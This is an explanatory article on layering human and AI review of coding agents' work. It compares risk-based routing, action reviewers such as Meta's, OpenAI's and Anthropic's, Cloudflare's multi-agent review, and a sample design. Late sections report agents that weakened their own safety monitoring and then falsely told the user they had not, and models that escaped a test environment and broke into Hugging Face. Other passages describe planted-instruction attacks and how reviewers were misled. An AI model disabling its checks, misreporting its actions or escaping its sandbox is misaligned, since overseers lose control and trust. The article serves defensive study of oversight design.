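Here D is the number of defects that reach the layer, c is the share of them it catches, and H is the average harm from one escaped defect. N is the number of changes the layer reviews, r is the cost of each review, and F is the total cost of its false alarms.

Suppose agents write 1,000 changes and 60 defects remain after the automatic checks. A human review costs $50 per change and catches 40 percent of the defects. A risk score picks out 200 changes that contain 36 of the 60 defects. For simplicity, suppose also that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

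| Changes reviewed | Cost | Defects caught | Cost per defect caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $50,000 | 24 | $2,083 |
| Riskiest 200 | $10,000 | 14.4 | $694 |
| Other 800 | $40,000 | 9.6 | $4,167 |

If each escaped defect costs $3,000, the team is $11,200 better off reviewing only the riskiest 200 items than reviewing everything. Reviewing those 200 costs $10,000 and prevents $43,200 of harm, while reviewing everything costs $50,000 and prevents $72,000. The other 800 reviews cost more than the harm they prevent, even though reviewing everything costs an average of only $2,083 per defect caught.

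This gain comes entirely from the ranking. A random sample of 200 changes would contain about 12 defects, and the cost per defect would again be $2,083. The ranking should also account for harm, since a help page may contain more mistakes than the payment system but do much less damage.

The team could instead spend all $50,000 on the riskiest 200, at $250 each. The reviewers would then have to catch more than two-thirds of the 36 defects to beat the 24 caught by reviewing everything. In the older experiments, one person checking a short program usually caught between a third and a half of its defects.

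### Choosing what a person reviews

Meta's RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, uses a risk score to decide which code changes can merge without human review. The score comes from a model that predicts which changes will cause production incidents. Meta's example of a target is to flag 10 percent of changes and catch 60 percent of those that would cause an incident.

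Most AI-written changes with a low score must also satisfy fixed rules and a model critic, which has to report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person. Approved changes then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

Meta adjusts the threshold to the source of the change. For automated tools with a strong safety record, the safest 50 percent of changes can qualify, compared with 20 percent for other AI tools and, by default, 5 percent for people. Meta also raised one threshold from 25 to 50 percent and says safety stayed stable. But it reports incidents and undone changes only for the whole period, so outsiders can't compare safety under the two thresholds.

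The main danger is that the system rates a risky change as safe. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring the routing decisions. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) concludes that information available when a pull request arrives can help teams sort their queue, but that teams shouldn't use it to decide whether to accept the code.

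A team can monitor its routing by sending a random sample of low-risk changes to a human reviewer. In the invented example, 24 defects remain among the 800 low-risk changes and a reviewer catches 40 percent, so it takes about 83 reviews to find one defect. The sample catches few defects, but over several months it can show whether the risk score still works.

### What order to run the layers in

It is cheaper to have a person read a nearly final version of a change, after the agent has fixed what the tests and the AI critic found, because a change often goes through several versions. At the internet company Cloudflare, AI reviewers look at the average pull request 2.7 times as engineers push fixes. If a person read every version at $50 each, reviewing the average pull request would cost $135.

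For serious changes, it may be better for the person to review the code before seeing the critic's comments, since reviewers might search less widely once they have read them.

People can also review an agent's plan before it writes any code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Users may reject a plan because of a preference rather than a defect, so these figures aren't catch rates. But they suggest that people think harder about a plan than about repeated permission requests. A plan for the invoice page would also have given somebody the chance to mention the existing export module.

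### Which layers may block

A false alarm from an advisory layer takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while one from a blocking layer stops good work until someone overrules it. If three blocking layers each wrongly stop 5 percent of good changes and their false alarms are independent, the pipeline stops 14 percent of good changes (1 − 0.95³). Five such layers would stop 23 percent. If the layers all blocked the same good changes, the figure would stay at 5 percent.

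When defects are rare, even a single accurate layer can block more good changes than defective ones. Suppose the 60 defects in the invented example are in 60 different changes, and a critic blocks half of those and 5 percent of the 940 good ones. It would block 30 defective changes and 47 good ones.

Requiring a second stage to confirm each flag can reduce false alarms, but it also lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Anthropic's action classifier has a fast first stage that is biased towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

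| | Harmless actions blocked | Employees' real cases of overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Over 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

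Even at a 0.4 percent false alarm rate, a long session with 200 harmless actions under review has about a 55 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic therefore returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue. A false alarm then disrupts the work much less than it would if it ended the session.

Too many false alarms can also leave a team without the check altogether. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who are repeatedly refused by mistake may switch it off or grant broader permissions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

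A layer can also send doubtful work to a person, as Meta's does. If the layer is wrong, that person does one unnecessary review. Blocking makes most sense for checks that are rarely wrong, such as a secret scanner, or that provide evidence, such as a critic that supplies a failing test.

### A second agent in place of the permission prompt

Trained AI reviewers can make most of the decisions that coding agents used to put to their users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact an unfamiliar website, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

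In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review examined them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The snapshot doesn't give a catch rate, because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. OpenAI measured catch rates on synthetic cases instead.

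| Synthetic test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Agent does more than the user wanted, such as weakening security | 90.3% |
| Attacker's planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All planted instructions, including deleting or altering data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark, with at least one action refused | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues say many of the misses in the third row were actions that weren't serious enough to refuse.

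The team also lists several limits. Testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the team doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. It also doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model's requests could look harmless.

A later outside test was less favourable to Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with harmful instructions planted in material that the agent would read. The attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, well below the catch rates in OpenAI's own tests. However, the tests used different attacks, Anthropic competes with OpenAI,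 and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode, Anthropic's equivalent of Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it had few attacks left to stop.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

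| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. If their misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only 6. Adding a person's approval to auto mode would therefore have raised the total caught by about half a percentage point, while interrupting the person for every prompt.

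The result applies to quick permission prompts, not to human review in general. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Their catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A person who saw three prompts a week might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

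### Cloudflare's review system

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a working system for finished code. Up to seven AI reviewers examine a change, each covering one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. Their instructions list what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, shouldn't report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then merges duplicate findings, drops weak ones, checks doubtful ones against the code and posts a single comment.

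The number of reviewers depends on the change.

| Tier | Which changes | Agents, including the coordinator | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Larger changes, or any that touch security-sensitive files | 7 or more | $1.68 |

Changes that touch many files also move up a tier. Size is a convenient but unreliable measure of risk. The nine-line change that introduced a memory error into curl would have counted as trivial unless the name of its file or folder suggested a link to security.

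Cloudflare's review system leans towards approval. It approves a change with a single warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings together suggest a risk, and blocks the merge if any finding is critical. An engineer can override a block by writing "break glass" in a comment, and the system records the override.

Over 30 days in March and April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 pull requests. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $3.25 per pull request, and half finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The reviewers reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Engineers used the override on 288 pull requests, or 0.6 percent.

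The low override rate suggests that engineers tolerate the blocks, but it doesn't show that the findings are right, because an engineer may find it easier to make an unnecessary change than to override the system. Cloudflare doesn't report a catch rate or how many findings people confirmed, so its figures show that such a system is affordable and fast, but not how much it adds.

Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. Its AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change fits the wider design or will break other systems that depend on the code, and to find errors that occur only with particular timing.

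### Making layers more independent

Separate critics often make the same mistakes, so adding another one isn't enough. A team can also give each layer different information. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes three checks from the coding-agent company OpenHands. One model scores the agent's actions while it works, a second reads the code changes, and a third starts the program and uses it as a customer would. The third could catch a button that does nothing even if the code looks reasonable. Wang and Smith don't report how much the three checks' findings overlap.

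Withholding information from an automated check can also help. Anthropic's action classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Adding the explanations and files made the classifier worse on Anthropic's tests of overreach. When it saw only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest cases of overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

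OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design, in which the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. More context helps a reviewer tell whether an action is safe, but it also gives the agent or an attacker more ways to influence the decision. No published test compares the two designs with everything else held equal.

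Using different methods is the best-supported way to make checks fail independently. In Dong's test on data tables, a rule-based validator and a model critic missed largely unrelated faults, while the two language models in Song's study shared many misses. A team with one critic and few tests will therefore often gain more from better tests than from a second critic.

Layers should also have different incentives. Training rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks, so it may treat a check as an obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason to leave approval of the coding agent's actions to a separate agent whose only job is to judge them.

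A model also judges work more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes right after producing them. In one coding test, when models rated patches in a fresh conversation, a correct patch had a 99 percent chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. The chance fell to 89 percent when the models rated patches in the same reply in which they wrote them, mostly because faulty patches got better ratings. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

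Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. The bias was weaker when the model judged work by people or other models, so a team that tests its critic on someone else's code may overestimate how well the critic will judge its own code.

A reviewer should therefore start in a new conversation, with the work presented as a user's submission. Song found that a new session barely changes which defects a model lists, but Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings and approvals instead. Both results can hold, because a model may find the same fault in either conversation but excuse it more readily in the original one.

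### Keeping the checks outside the agent's control

A measured catch rate applies only if the check runs as it did in the test and the agent isn't trying to get past it. Neither condition holds when an agent works around its checks, so the published rate may then be a poor measure of the real risk.

This can happen without hostile intent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work. In both cases, the agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user that it hadn't weakened the monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

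The agent should therefore not be able to change its own checks, their settings or their records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how administrators can set requirements that users can't override, such as keeping the agent in a sandbox. OpenAI's security team also uses logs of the agent's actions, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

Repeated attempts can weaken a check too. Suppose each harmful action an agent attempts has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the reviewer. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 65 percent. If the agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, the chance falls to 27 percent. OpenAI stops the agent's turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's limits are three in a row or 20 in a session, after which a person takes over.

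An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27 and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A team that counts such a tool as a layer of oversight should measure both how often it raises an alert and how often people respond in time.

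### A design for one coding agent

The online shop could run its agent in a sandbox with a copy of the code and invented customer records, but no password for the live database. Before the agent acts outside the sandbox, a separate model would decide whether to allow the action, using a fresh conversation that contains the developer's instructions and the exact action. After three refusals in a row, the agent would stop and ask the developer. Only a person would be able to approve an action that affects live customer data or payments, or that changes the checks.

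A developer approves a short plan and a list of requirements before the agent starts any work that touches logins, payments or customer data. For the invoice page, the requirements would be that customers can see only their own invoices and that the page uses the existing export module.

The tests, CodeQL and the secret scanner run on every version of the code, and any of them can block that version. If one crashes or runs out of time, the shop treats the check as incomplete, not as a pass. A critic based on a different model then reads the whole repository and runs the code. It can comment on anything worth a developer's time, but it can block a version only by supplying a test that fails.

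After the agent has made its repairs, a person reviews the riskiest fifth of changes and a random 5 percent of the others. Any change to sensitive code, tests or agent instructions counts as high-risk, whatever its score. On the most serious changes, the reviewer reads the code before reading the critic's comments. Low-risk changes merge after an hour's delay, and only if the team can easily undo them.

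| Choice | Evidence for it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 93 percent of actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside one | What the sandbox should contain |
| Separate action reviewer | Khullar and colleagues' tests, and Anthropic's comparison with human approval | Which actions always need a person |
| Plan approval | Users reject far more plans than permission requests, which is only indirect evidence | Which tasks need a plan |
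| Critic that blocks only with a failing test | Experts judged that about 61 percent of AI review comments identified a real issue | Accepting that some correct objections won't block a change |
| Different model as critic | Usually fewer shared mistakes, though the benefit varies widely | Which model to choose |
| Code before comments | Reviewers comment on fewer parts of the code after seeing AI comments, but the remedy is untested | Using it only for serious changes |
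| Human review of the riskiest fifth | The cost rule, if the risk score works | The cut-off and the size of the random sample |
| Checks outside the agent's control | Incidents at OpenAI, but no measurement of how much this helps | How much inconvenience to accept |

With the invented figures, people would review 240 of the 1,000 changes for $12,000, and a critic at Cloudflare's prices would add about $3,250. The reviewers would catch about 15 of the 60 remaining defects, compared with 24 if they reviewed everything. The shop would save $38,000 on human review and let through about nine more defects, or one for every $4,167 saved. If a defect in a low-risk change would typically cost more than $4,167, the shop should have people review more changes, starting with the next riskiest.
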